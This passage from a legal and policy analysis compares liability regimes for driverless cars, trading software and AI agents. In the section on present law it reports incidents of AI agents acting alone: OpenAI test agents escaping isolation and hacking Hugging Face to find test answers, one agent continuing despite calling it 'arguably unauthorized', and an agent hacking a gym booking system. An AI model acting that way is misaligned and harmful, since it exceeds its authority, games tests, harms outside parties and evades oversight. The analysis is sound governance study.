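| France | Manufacturer | Keep the system driving safely | Criminal liability for death or injury, if at fault | In force |
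| Australia | One certified corporation | Keep the system safe so far as practicable | Regulator investigates; executives can be liable | Planned |
| California | Manufacturer with a permit | Answer emergency crews and clear closed areas | Notice without a fine; limits on the permit | In force, partly phased |
| Texas | Owner of the driving system | Obey traffic law and stop safely after a failure | Citation; loss of authorisation | In force |
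| Arizona | Company that files the statement | Obey traffic law and stop safely after a failure | Citation | In force |
| Great Britain | Self-driving entity and licensed operator | Entity: safe driving. Operator: respond to problems | Mainly civil sanctions | Mostly not in force |

Countries' rules for driverless cars are more alike than their different terms make them seem. Germany and Japan designate a human, but in both countries a company must appoint that person and ensure the work is done. Companies in California employ remote staff who do some of the same tasks, and the state now sets standards for their training. The countries differ in who faces legal consequences when something goes wrong. In Germany, an individual supervisor can be personally liable for a bad decision, while the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission decided against a new offence for control-room staff.

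No study appears to have compared injuries under these different regimes, and one would be hard to do now because neither the British nor the Australian scheme is operating. Most of the large-scale evidence comes from American cities, where the rules require no supervisor for each vehicle. Waymo publishes crash figures for individual cities, but Phoenix has wide, dry streets and San Francisco has hills and fog, so a difference in crashes between them would be little evidence of the law's effect.

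The arguments about the choice are good, but they rest mostly on reasoning rather than measurement. Giannini and Kwik call a requirement for permanent human oversight a "crude fix" that conflicts with what is known about human attention and often cancels the benefits of automation. This is an argument against making a person watch each car, but a weaker one against the German and Japanese supervisors, who mainly respond to signals.

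In *A Model of Proactive Regulation for Autonomous Digital Systems*, Stamp (2025) prefers the British approach over laws like Germany's, which spread liability among drivers, owners and manufacturers. Stamp argues that regulators should settle each company's responsibilities before it sells anything, because large technology companies gain influence over regulators and become harder to hold to account after an accident. The argument is plausible, but California's experience suggests that setting rules in advance isn't enough. Waymo already had a permit and was clearly responsible for its cars in May, and the DMV still had to step in again in November.

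A company seems the better choice for the main responsibility, because most serious faults will be in software that a supervisor can't change. A named human is still useful for answering emergency crews and making decisions such as whether to cross a white line, as long as that person isn't blamed for faults in the machine. It is unknown whether dividing responsibility between two companies would work better than giving it to one. Germany's division between manufacturer and keeper is the closest test, but it also involves a human supervisor, so even a good record there would not settle the question for Britain.

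## Financial firms that answer for software acting alone

Financial regulators had to deal with unsupervised software well before transport regulators did. A trading program can send thousands of orders in the time a person takes to read one, so nobody can approve each one. Regulators hold the licensed firm responsible for its program and require the firm to have controls on it. British regulators also make named managers accountable for parts of the business. Unlike most of the Automated Vehicles Act, these rules are in force, and at least one large failure shows how they work in practice.

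### Limits, alarms and a way to stop every order

The EU's rules on automated trading come from a directive known as MiFID II and a detailed regulation under it, which have applied since January 2018. Britain carried them into its own law when it left the EU. They cover trading in which a computer decides matters such as the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human involvement. A firm that trades this way must:

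- test its programs away from the live market before using or substantially changing them, and have someone chosen by senior management authorise their release;
- block orders that break preset limits on price, value or volume, and disable a program that has repeated a strategy too many times until a member of staff turns it back on;
- monitor trading in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of a problem;
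- have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every exchange.

People set the program's limits beforehand and do little while it runs except respond to alerts. As another safeguard, an exchange must be able to reject orders that exceed the exchange's own limits and to halt trading when prices move sharply.

A firm that buys its trading software from another company is still fully responsible for it, but a small firm may struggle to get a large supplier to explain the code.

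The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule in November 2010. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls "reasonably designed" to stop mistaken or duplicate orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. A broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The rule applies even when a customer directs the trading and the broker only supplies the connection, so a broker must guard against its customers' faulty programs as well as its own.

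### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, broke this rule on 1 August 2012, according to the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the order's findings.

Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, so Power Peg would no longer stop if switched on. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the change.

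In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's old activation setting. Knight installed the code in stages, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 automated emails that identified the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the reused setting activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades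 in about 45 minutes.

Senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders, and its monitoring tool neither raised alerts nor displayed the limits. Knight also had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system, so they searched for the problem while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

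Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of 74 others that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million. Some other investors gained and others lost. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. Eleven months later, Knight's parent company merged with another trading firm.

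#### What the regulator punished

The SEC found that Knight had no adequate controls at the last point before orders reached the market, no automatic limit for the whole firm, and poor procedures for installing code and handling emergencies. The SEC thought a "simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the disaster. In its compliance reviews, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The firm had also missed a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

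The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty in the first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss.

The SEC punished Knight mainly for its weak controls, not for the trades themselves. A firm with good controls and bad luck might not have broken the market access rule. Britain's driverless-vehicle operators will be in a similar position. But the SEC also found that Knight had broken rules on short selling, which means selling shares the seller doesn't own. The router had mislabelled these sales, and Knight had not arranged to borrow the shares. Nobody at Knight chose to do this, but the SEC held the firm responsible, much as a self-driving entity will answer for traffic infractions under the 2024 Act. Knight settled, so no court tested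 that reasoning.

The annual certificate did little good. Such a certificate is useful only if the person signing it has a reason to find out whether it is true. Knight's chief executive had signed one in March 2012 without noticing that, through a drafting error, it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements, and all of them believed that Knight complied.

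### Managers who answer by name

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime tries to provide that reason. It has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval before taking the job and has a Statement of Responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business they are accountable for. The certification part covers less senior staff who could do serious harm, including people who approve trading programs for use. Their employer must check each year that they are fit for their work.

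The regulators are the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the regulators can act against a senior manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. This is stricter than the 2024 Act, which generally requires a senior manager's consent or connivance. But a senior manager isn't automatically at fault when something goes wrong.

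Suppose a bank's head of lending lets an AI agent decide small loans. The developer updates the underlying model, and the agent starts refusing most self-employed applicants. The head of lending is still accountable, because lending is their area, but it is harder to say what they should have done. Checking a sample of decisions every week would probably count as a reasonable step, but they may have had no way to know the update would have this effect.

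The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to study how AI could change retail financial services. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) describes five roles a human can have alongside an AI system and assesses how well the Senior Managers Regime would work for each.

| Human's role | What the AI system does | How the regime works |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | Effectively |
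| Collaborator | Plans and acts with the human | Effectively |
| Consultant | Recommends, while the human decides | Effectively, though the human may need to challenge its output |
| Approver | Prepares actions for the human to authorise | Accountability is clear, but oversight is harder |
| Observer | Acts within set limits, while the human monitors results | Accountability is clear, but real human control is hard to prove |

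Mills also warns of a "potential gap" between the decisions AI systems make and the regulator's ability to find someone who was responsible in practice. This seems to conflict with the table, where accountability stays clear throughout. The most likely explanation is that the regulator will always be able to identify the accountable manager, but may struggle to show that this person could have prevented the harm. If regulators interpret "reasonable steps" generously, the head of lending will not be held responsible, because nobody could have foreseen the change. If they interpret it strictly, a manager could lose their career over a fault in another company's model, and sensible people may refuse the job.

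No firm told Mills that the basic model of accountability should change, but firms wanted clearer guidance on reasonable steps. Guidance would help, although a manager could complete a detailed checklist without thinking and then use it as an easy defence. Mills expects that better tools for testing and monitoring models could make those steps easier to take. He also argues that personal accountability can stop a firm from treating penalties as just another cost of growing quickly. That is a good reason to keep the regime, since a fine that a large bank hardly notices could still end a manager's career.

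Mills recommended that the FCA track how much autonomy firms give their AI systems and clarify how existing rules apply, but left the decision to the FCA. In November 2026 the FCA stated its expectations for AI agents and emphasised that firms must communicate transparently (O’Hanlon 2026, *FCA emphasises ‘consumer transparency’ in AI expectations*).

### Supervising the supplier directly

A bank's managers can't retrain a model that belongs to another company. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of financial firms' "high-materiality" systems, broadly the ones that matter most (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). The FCA has warned firms about "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026).

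Britain can already supervise such suppliers under its critical third parties regime, whose detailed rules took effect in January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the two financial regulators then oversee those services jointly. The supplier must follow six fundamental rules, as Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* explains. Its duties include annual self-assessments, tests of how it would cope with a disruption, and incident exercises.

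The Treasury's first four designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). It does not appear to have designated any company specifically for supplying AI models, and independent developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Google and Microsoft also sell AI models, but the regulators oversee only the particular services that the financial system depends on.

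The UK's critical third parties regime could cover an AI developer, because its test doesn't depend on the technology. The House of Commons Treasury Committee has said that the government may need to designate AI firms as their use grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). Many of those firms are foreign, and Reed and colleagues warn that their home governments may object.

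Even then, a designated developer would have a much narrower duty than an authorised self-driving entity. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says that oversight is limited to the resilience of a supplier's services and that designation is not the same as authorisation. A model could run without interruption and still make bad lending decisions, for which the bank would remain responsible. A model used by three small lenders could harm thousands of borrowers without threatening the financial system, so its developer would not qualify for designation.

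Direct supervision would be most useful where many firms rely on the same model. If ten banks used one model to assess borrowers, they might all stop lending to the same group at once. Each bank would see only its own refusals, but a regulator with access to the developer might spot the common cause. Mills suggested that the FCA consider asking the government to extend its powers under the regime, which currently cover only systemic problems.

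### How far the comparison with trading holds

Trading rules are easier to write than rules for many AI agents because trading software has a narrow task. A firm can express most of the important limits as numbers, such as the highest price or the largest order. If a customer told an AI agent to find cheaper health insurance, a spending limit would stop it from paying too much but wouldn't reveal that the new policy excludes the customer's heart condition. Agents that mainly make payments are more like trading software. Mills reports that payment companies are developing spending controls for these agents, along with records that link each transaction to the agent and the customer's consent.

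Stopping an agent can be harder too. A trading firm can cancel orders that haven't gone through, although it may be stuck with trades that have. If the operator switches off the insurance agent after it has cancelled the old policy but before it has bought the new one, the customer is left uninsured. The operator would need a safe way to finish or reverse the task as well as an off switch.

Knight could also measure its loss in dollars, and it bore the loss itself. When a lending agent wrongly refuses people, the applicants bear much of the harm, and many never learn why the bank turned them down. The bank may not notice the problem for months and has less financial reason to look for it. Lending would therefore have to rely more on penalties and inspections to expose and discourage errors, as trading losses do in the stock market.

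AI agents also usually have no equivalent of an exchange, which can reject an order before it does damage. An agent can email customers, change records and sign up for services without any single organisation seeing all of it. Some harmful actions do pass through an organisation that could block them. A bank that lets AI agents move customers' money could have a duty, similar to an American broker's, to block suspicious or excessive payments, whoever runs the agent. That duty wouldn't help if the agent deleted a customer's records.

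Despite these differences, much of what went wrong at Knight had little to do with trading. The firm needed alerts that people would read, an automatic limit, a rule about when to disconnect and someone to check the installation. An operator could adopt all four for an AI agent without understanding how the model reaches its decisions. But Power Peg was conspicuous because it produced millions of trades from 212 orders. These controls would be much less likely to catch an agent that made a modest number of plausible but harmful decisions.

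## Who answers for an AI agent under present law

No country appears to have an equivalent for AI agents of the self-driving entity or the licensed operator. Anyone an agent harms has to rely on general law, which courts mostly developed for people and ordinary machines. In July 2026 a group of agents broke into another company's platform without anyone telling them to, and the resulting lawsuits are testing how well that law works.

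### The July 2026 break-in

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do, and had tried to isolate them from the internet. The agents got out anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face reported an intrusion, and five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were behind the attack.

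OpenAI accepted responsibility in the everyday sense, but this does not settle whether it is legally liable. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the incident "should never have occurred" and describes it as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". The company also admitted that one of its teams had noticed agents getting unauthorised internet access in late May, and that some early signs should have led to a faster response. It paused some training and tightened its security.

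Hugging Face is the obvious claimant, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said it would not take legal action for now and that US law needed to change, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* In September, a public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI, asking a California court to bar the company from accessing computers without permission. LASST says that responding to the incident diverted its work and resources, according to Lotz (2026), *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*.

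California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). Neither case appears to have produced a ruling by early December.

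This case is easy in one respect, because OpenAI trained the models, designed the test and ran the agents. Other incidents involve more parties. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that a Meta model hacked another company during a security test, and that Meta blamed an outside testing firm for mistakenly giving the model internet access. In Australia, a man asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). The man had asked for something harmless, the agent's developer had probably never heard of the gym, and the person who lost a place had dealt with neither.

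### Negligence and what a company could have foreseen

Most civil claims over AI agents will probably be for negligence. In California, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their loss. A defendant is not usually liable for harm it could not reasonably have foreseen. This is a problem for claims over agents, because much of an agent's value comes from finding methods nobody specified. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who argues that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can see how the system works.

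A lot depends on how specific the foresight has to be. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have predicted that its agents would attack Hugging Face specifically. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the risk more broadly, saying that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". The broader description seems more convincing, because a model good enough at hacking to need such a test may also be good enough to escape from it.

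The complaint also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's introduction does not state how many of those cases came before July. But each reported incident makes it harder for OpenAI and its competitors to call the next one unforeseeable.

The claimant still has to show that the company was careless, and OpenAI's own investigation may help with that. OpenAI has software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running that software on these tests. It found that the version it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that running a model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure during this test by a factor of more than 100.

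OpenAI could reply that these findings rely on hindsight, and that testing a model's full hacking ability requires leaving some protections off. The second point reasonably explains letting the models attempt attacks, but it doesn't explain why nobody was monitoring their reasoning, since monitoring would not have stopped them from attempting the test.

The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI found out. The company says its own security alert on 19 July led it to the agents, while California says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. This may matter in court, because a company that relies on its victims to report a problem will struggle to show it was monitoring its agents properly.

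A smaller claimant, such as the person who lost a place in the fitness class, would have a harder case. That person has no internal investigation to quote, and courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes to ease both difficulties for the large general-purpose models that agents run on. Courts would recognise economic and emotional injury when a model behaves in a way that closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. If the behaviour resembled a crime or an intentional civil wrong, the claimant could put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This would help people who have no access to the company's internal records, but a developer that had taken every sensible precaution might still have to defend itself at trial.

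#### California's bar on blaming the AI

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) explains that courts may struggle to apply ideas like foreseeability and blame to systems that behave unpredictably. Two child-safety and social-media safety groups sponsored the bill, and labour unions supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316*.

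The bar is narrow. A company can still argue that its conduct did not cause the injury, that someone else shares the blame, or that it could not have foreseen what happened. The last argument may be hard to separate from the forbidden one, since "the agent did this by itself" and "nobody could have predicted that the agent would do this" often describe the same event.

The new law will probably have most effect on causation. Courts sometimes excuse a careless defendant because an independent force, such as another person's deliberate crime, came between the carelessness and the harm. The California Legislature's *AB 316*, an analysis of the bill, warns that an AI system's output may similarly appear detached from human control. Under the new law, a developer can no longer present its own agent as the independent force. A Texas law that took effect on the same day focuses on intentional misconduct,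 according to JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*. It therefore offers less to someone hurt by an agent when no one intended the harm.

### When an agent counts as a defective product

Product liability largely avoids the question of foresight. The claimant has to show that a product was defective and caused harm, but usually not that the maker was careless. Clifford Chance's *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?* explains that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends this rule to software and AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

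The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, not companies for the cost of a hack. The model mainly responsible for the July attack was also an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell. American law presents a different obstacle, because its standard product liability rules were written for physical goods. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note in *Operational Agency* that an influential summary of those rules refers to "tangible personal property".

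Even for an agent on sale to the public, it is unclear what counts as a defect. Unlike a car with failing brakes, the Australian agent completed its task and got its user into the class. It was probably still defective, because people are entitled to expect that an agent won't break into a computer to finish an errand. The Next Web reports that no court has settled the point. Clifford Chance sees a remaining gap in EU law when a non-defective agent causes harm while acting independently. The European Commission had proposed a second directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it after industry groups objected.

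American courts also impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) explains that this liability covers unusual activities that remain very risky even with reasonable care. Testing hacking agents with their safeguards off might qualify. But these tests are becoming routine at AI companies, without necessarily becoming safer, which weakens the argument that they are unusual.

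### An employee, a tool or neither

An employer is liable for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. *Insuring emerging risks* suggests that courts could plausibly extend this rule to AI agents that act for a developer or a user. Clifford Chance, writing with the chief legal officer of SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, says this would not work. The rule requires a human employee who is primarily responsible for the harm, and there may be no such person when an autonomous agent causes it.

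Clifford Chance is probably right about the law as it stands, but courts have extended old rules before. Mukherjee and Chang cite Roman law, under which enslaved people were not legal persons but could trade using a fund their master had given them. The master was fully liable for deals he had ordered, but otherwise only up to the value of the fund. A modern version might make a firm fully liable for what it told an agent to do, and liable up to a limit for anything else the agent did. Such a limit might be fair to a trading partner who knew about it, but not to a stranger whose computer the agent had broken into.

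A simpler approach would be to treat the agent as a tool and hold whoever uses it responsible. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* goes further and would treat an agent's acts as those of the company that runs it. For example, if Google ran another developer's model on its own hardware, Google would answer for it. Where the law requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had intended the act, even if nobody at the company had.

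That last step is meant to address a difficulty with the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The law requires intent, and no court has decided how to find intent when software breaks in by itself. On 5 August a US appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in a claim under that law against Perplexity, an AI company whose agents had covertly entered Amazon customers' accounts. But those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling doesn't settle what happens when no human asked for the access. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, also sees a possible gap in a 1990 hacking statute. The firm asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause such harm should be an offence.

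LASST has tried to meet the requirement in two ways. It alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, but a court would have to treat software as having knowledge to accept this. It also alleges that people at OpenAI caused the entry with knowledge or "willful blindness". That claim is more conventional, and LASST will need evidence of what particular people knew. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act, by contrast, does not take state of mind into account. A civil rule against unauthorised access by a company's agents could also leave it out, which seems better than holding trials about what a model meant.

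### Contracts that an agent makes

Contract law is clearer about agents, at least between people who deal with each other. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has written a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no legal force until a country adopts it. According to Reed and colleagues, the model law makes whoever uses an automated system responsible for the transactions it makes, unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way.

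If a firm's purchasing agent orders 500 office chairs instead of 50, the firm has to pay, because a seller has no reason to question an order of that size. But if the agent offers £9,000 for a £90 chair, the seller ought to suspect a fault and can't hold the firm to the price. This rule is sensible because the firm chose to use the agent and the seller usually can't see the agent's instructions. It may be harder to apply when both sides use agents, since someone will have to decide which errors the seller's software should have detected.

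A contract can also settle in advance who pays if an agent fails. Japan's government has published model contracts that encourage AI developers and their customers to do this. But Clifford Chance points out that these contracts do not cover harm to third parties. For example, Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and the person removed from the fitness class had no agreement with the man whose agent removed them.

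### Guidance in Britain and Singapore, and duties in the EU

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, publishes statements on how the law of England and Wales applies to new technology. In January 2026 it consulted on a draft statement about liability for AI harms. The draft treats AI systems as having no legal personality, so only people and companies can be liable, under existing private law. Judges do not have to follow the Taskforce's statements, but may find them persuasive. Reed and colleagues were still citing the draft version in July.

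Singapore published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in the same month, advising organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, keep humans accountable, and add technical controls. The framework gives an injured person no right to compensation, but a firm that ignored such advice might find it harder to argue that it had been careful.

The EU AI Act divides binding duties between "providers" and "deployers". A provider develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. An integrator that builds a product on someone else's model can be the provider of that product. A deployer uses the system in its work, as when a bank uses an agent to assess loan applications. For high-risk uses such as loan assessment, the provider must manage the system's risks and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions,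 assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it performs. The duties are taking effect in stages, and those for high-risk systems are among the last.

This division resembles the British one between the self-driving entity and the licensed operator. But the AI Act is mainly meant to prevent harm, and does not specify who must compensate a victim. It is also written for cases where a provider supplies something to somebody else, so it fits the July incident poorly.

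Providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the EU. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this duty has "key limitations", and that similar incidents will go unreported unless regulators interpret it according to its purpose. It gives two earlier examples, a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. A company might argue that an internal prototype falls outside the duty because it is not yet on the market. Accepting that argument would exempt some of the most dangerous models when the company understands them least.

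### Whether duties have to reach the suppliers

Reed and colleagues think that rules aimed at the user of an AI agent will increasingly fail. Their argument has five steps:

1. Regulators hold a firm responsible because they assume that it can predict the risks of its activities, control them, and explain any failure.
2. The firm can do this only if it has both knowledge and control.
3. An agent that chooses its own methods weakens both.
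4. Much of the missing knowledge and control lies with the developer and the integrators.
5. Regulators should therefore give those companies duties too.

The third step is the most open to challenge. A firm that cannot predict an agent's decisions may still be able to limit their effects. Knight Capital did not know that its old trading code would start running again, but an automatic cap on its orders would have contained the damage. Reed and colleagues divide the governance of AI into identifying risks, adding safeguards, monitoring for failures and correcting them. Unpredictability is a serious problem for identifying risks but much less of one for monitoring, which exists because people don't foresee everything.

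The fourth step is stronger, at least for agents that run on another company's model. But the July incident shows that bringing the developer within the law's reach is not enough. OpenAI had nearly all the knowledge and control that anyone could have had, but knowledge can be as scattered inside one company as it is along a supply chain. One team saw the warning signs in May, a different team handled a related security problem on 5 July, and the leaders of that response did not understand what the agents had been doing.

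The main opposing view is that existing law is good enough, because anyone who chooses to use a tool answers for what it does. Reed and colleagues reply that this responsibility has never been absolute. People are liable for harm caused by their machines and human agents only if they could have foreseen it and should have taken precautions against it, so they would not be liable for harm by an AI agent that they could not have foreseen.

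This is a good reply on negligence, but it doesn't rule out strict liability. Parliament could make an agent's user pay for any harm it causes, foreseeable or not, and leave the user to recover the money from the supplier. The Independent Tribune quotes an expert who compares this to a homeowner suing a shop over a faulty product and the shop then pursuing the manufacturer. The chain works if each company can afford to pay and can sue the next one. A small business that accepted a large developer's standard terms may have signed away its claim. Strict liability also requires an identifiable user, which an agent with no traceable owner may not have.

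One can accept the tool view about compensation and still want duties on suppliers. The user may be the right person to pay the victim, but a user who must pay afterwards may still not know beforehand about a weakness that the developer knew of. A duty to disclose known faults would prevent some harm without reducing the user's responsibility. Microsoft funded the research by Reed and colleagues, but as a large AI supplier it would bear some of the extra duties they propose, so the funding is little reason to distrust this part of their argument.

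### Tracing blame through what the agent did

Mukherjee and Chang propose a way for courts to divide responsibility without changing who can be sued. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents to get the data, and they copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user asked for nothing illegal, the developer can say that it sells a general-purpose tool, and nobody can sue the agents.

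Their solution, "Operational Agency", treats three observable features of the AI system as evidence about the people behind it:

| What the court examines | What it stands in for |
|---|---|
| The goals the system pursued | Intent |
| How it predicted the results of its actions | Foresight |
| The safety measures built into it | The standard of care |

The court would then draw a graph of how each person, company and AI system influenced the others, and use it to apportion blame among the developer, any firm that adapted the model, the operator and the user. Mukherjee and Chang call this a legal fiction. They do not think AI systems are conscious or should become legal persons, and they want courts to focus on the human choices that shaped the agent, not on the agent itself.

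The July incident would give a court plenty of this evidence. OpenAI published extracts from its agents' written reasoning. In one, an agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on to solve its task. Other agents refused to take part. Under Mukherjee and Chang's approach, that extract would suggest that the system could recognise a boundary and was still inclined to cross it. A court could then ask which of OpenAI's training and testing decisions made that more likely.

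Records of what an agent did are more reliable than its stated reasoning. Of the three features, the safety measures are the most useful because they are direct evidence of what the company chose to build, and a court can compare them with what other developers do. The agent's goals are weaker evidence of anyone's intent. An agent that cheats on a test may have learned to do so in training without anyone wanting it to. Its cheating would then be better evidence of how carefully the developer trained and checked it than of what the developer intended.

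The method also depends on someone having kept records. OpenAI could reconstruct several weeks of its agents' activity, but the man with the gym booking may have little more than a confirmation email. A developer or operator that expected courts to examine its logs might keep fewer of them unless the law required it to preserve them.

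## What a licensing scheme for AI agent operators would look like

Under general law, someone harmed by an AI agent has to find out afterwards who was responsible. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will instead require a company to accept responsibility for a vehicle before it may drive itself. Lawmakers could require the same of the companies behind AI agents that act without human approval. This design is untried, since the Act's licensing rules are not yet in force.

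In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that the law has dealt with nonhuman legal persons, such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, for two thousand years, always through human officeholders whom it can find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents, by contrast, can act but have no legal status, and sometimes nobody identifiable is responsible for them. Rajagopalan thinks that making agents legal persons is neither necessary nor sufficient. A licence would at least put a known company in the officeholder's role.

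### Proposals that start with a user

Stamp turns the Act into a general model for "autonomous digital systems". It has seven parts:

1. The system can perform certain functions by itself with minimal human oversight.
2. An authorised entity develops the system, gives the regulator information about it, and answers for offences while it is running autonomously.
3. A user-in-charge has immunity during that time, but answers for offences at other times.
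4. There is a clear transition when the user takes back control.
5. Legal responsibility passes from one to the other at that transition.
6. The user loses immunity once the transition period has ended and they have control.
7. An independent agency investigates incidents.

Four of the model's seven parts concern the user, and Stamp explicitly leaves out vehicles that have none, such as robotaxis. The model suits robot-assisted surgery, another use Stamp suggests, because a surgeon is there to take over, but it does not suit an agent that runs unattended. Without a user, one company still answers for the system and an agency still investigates its failures, but nobody is required to notice a problem while it is happening. Stamp also says the model works best where the parties are easy to identify and national law can reach them, and neither condition is certain to hold for AI agents.

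*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, sorts AI agents into five levels and moves civil liability towards developers as the user's control shrinks. At levels 1 and 2, agents do narrow tasks under close oversight, and the user is mostly liable. At level 5, the closest to the case with no user, agents choose and carry out tasks with little human involvement, and developers bear more of the liability. The brief warns against removing users' liability entirely, because they might then release very autonomous agents carelessly. It also says users should take more care in choosing an agent than a car, because they can rely on official authorisation for a car but not for an agent.

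The Act has a single threshold, which is whether an authorised feature is driving, but Interface describes the Act as if it used levels of autonomy too. A scale may describe agents better, but a licensing law needs a threshold so that companies know whether they need a licence. The classification also has only two groups, developers and users. A bank with a control room and a person with a shopping assistant are both "users", although only the bank could employ staff to watch for trouble.

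The proposed "AI driver's licence" differs most from the Act, although its name suggests the closest resemblance. It would license the individual people who use advanced AI systems. They would take a course and an exam, lasting perhaps five to twelve hours in all, and AI suppliers would have to check that their customers had passed. This might reduce deliberate or ignorant misuse, but its supporters concede that the AI could still behave unsafely when the user behaves well. The scheme is poorly suited to agents that work unsupervised, because it would test people who are not controlling what the agent does.

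None of these proposals uses the Act's rules on licensed operators, which Parliament wrote for vehicles with nobody in position to take over.

### The parts of a scheme

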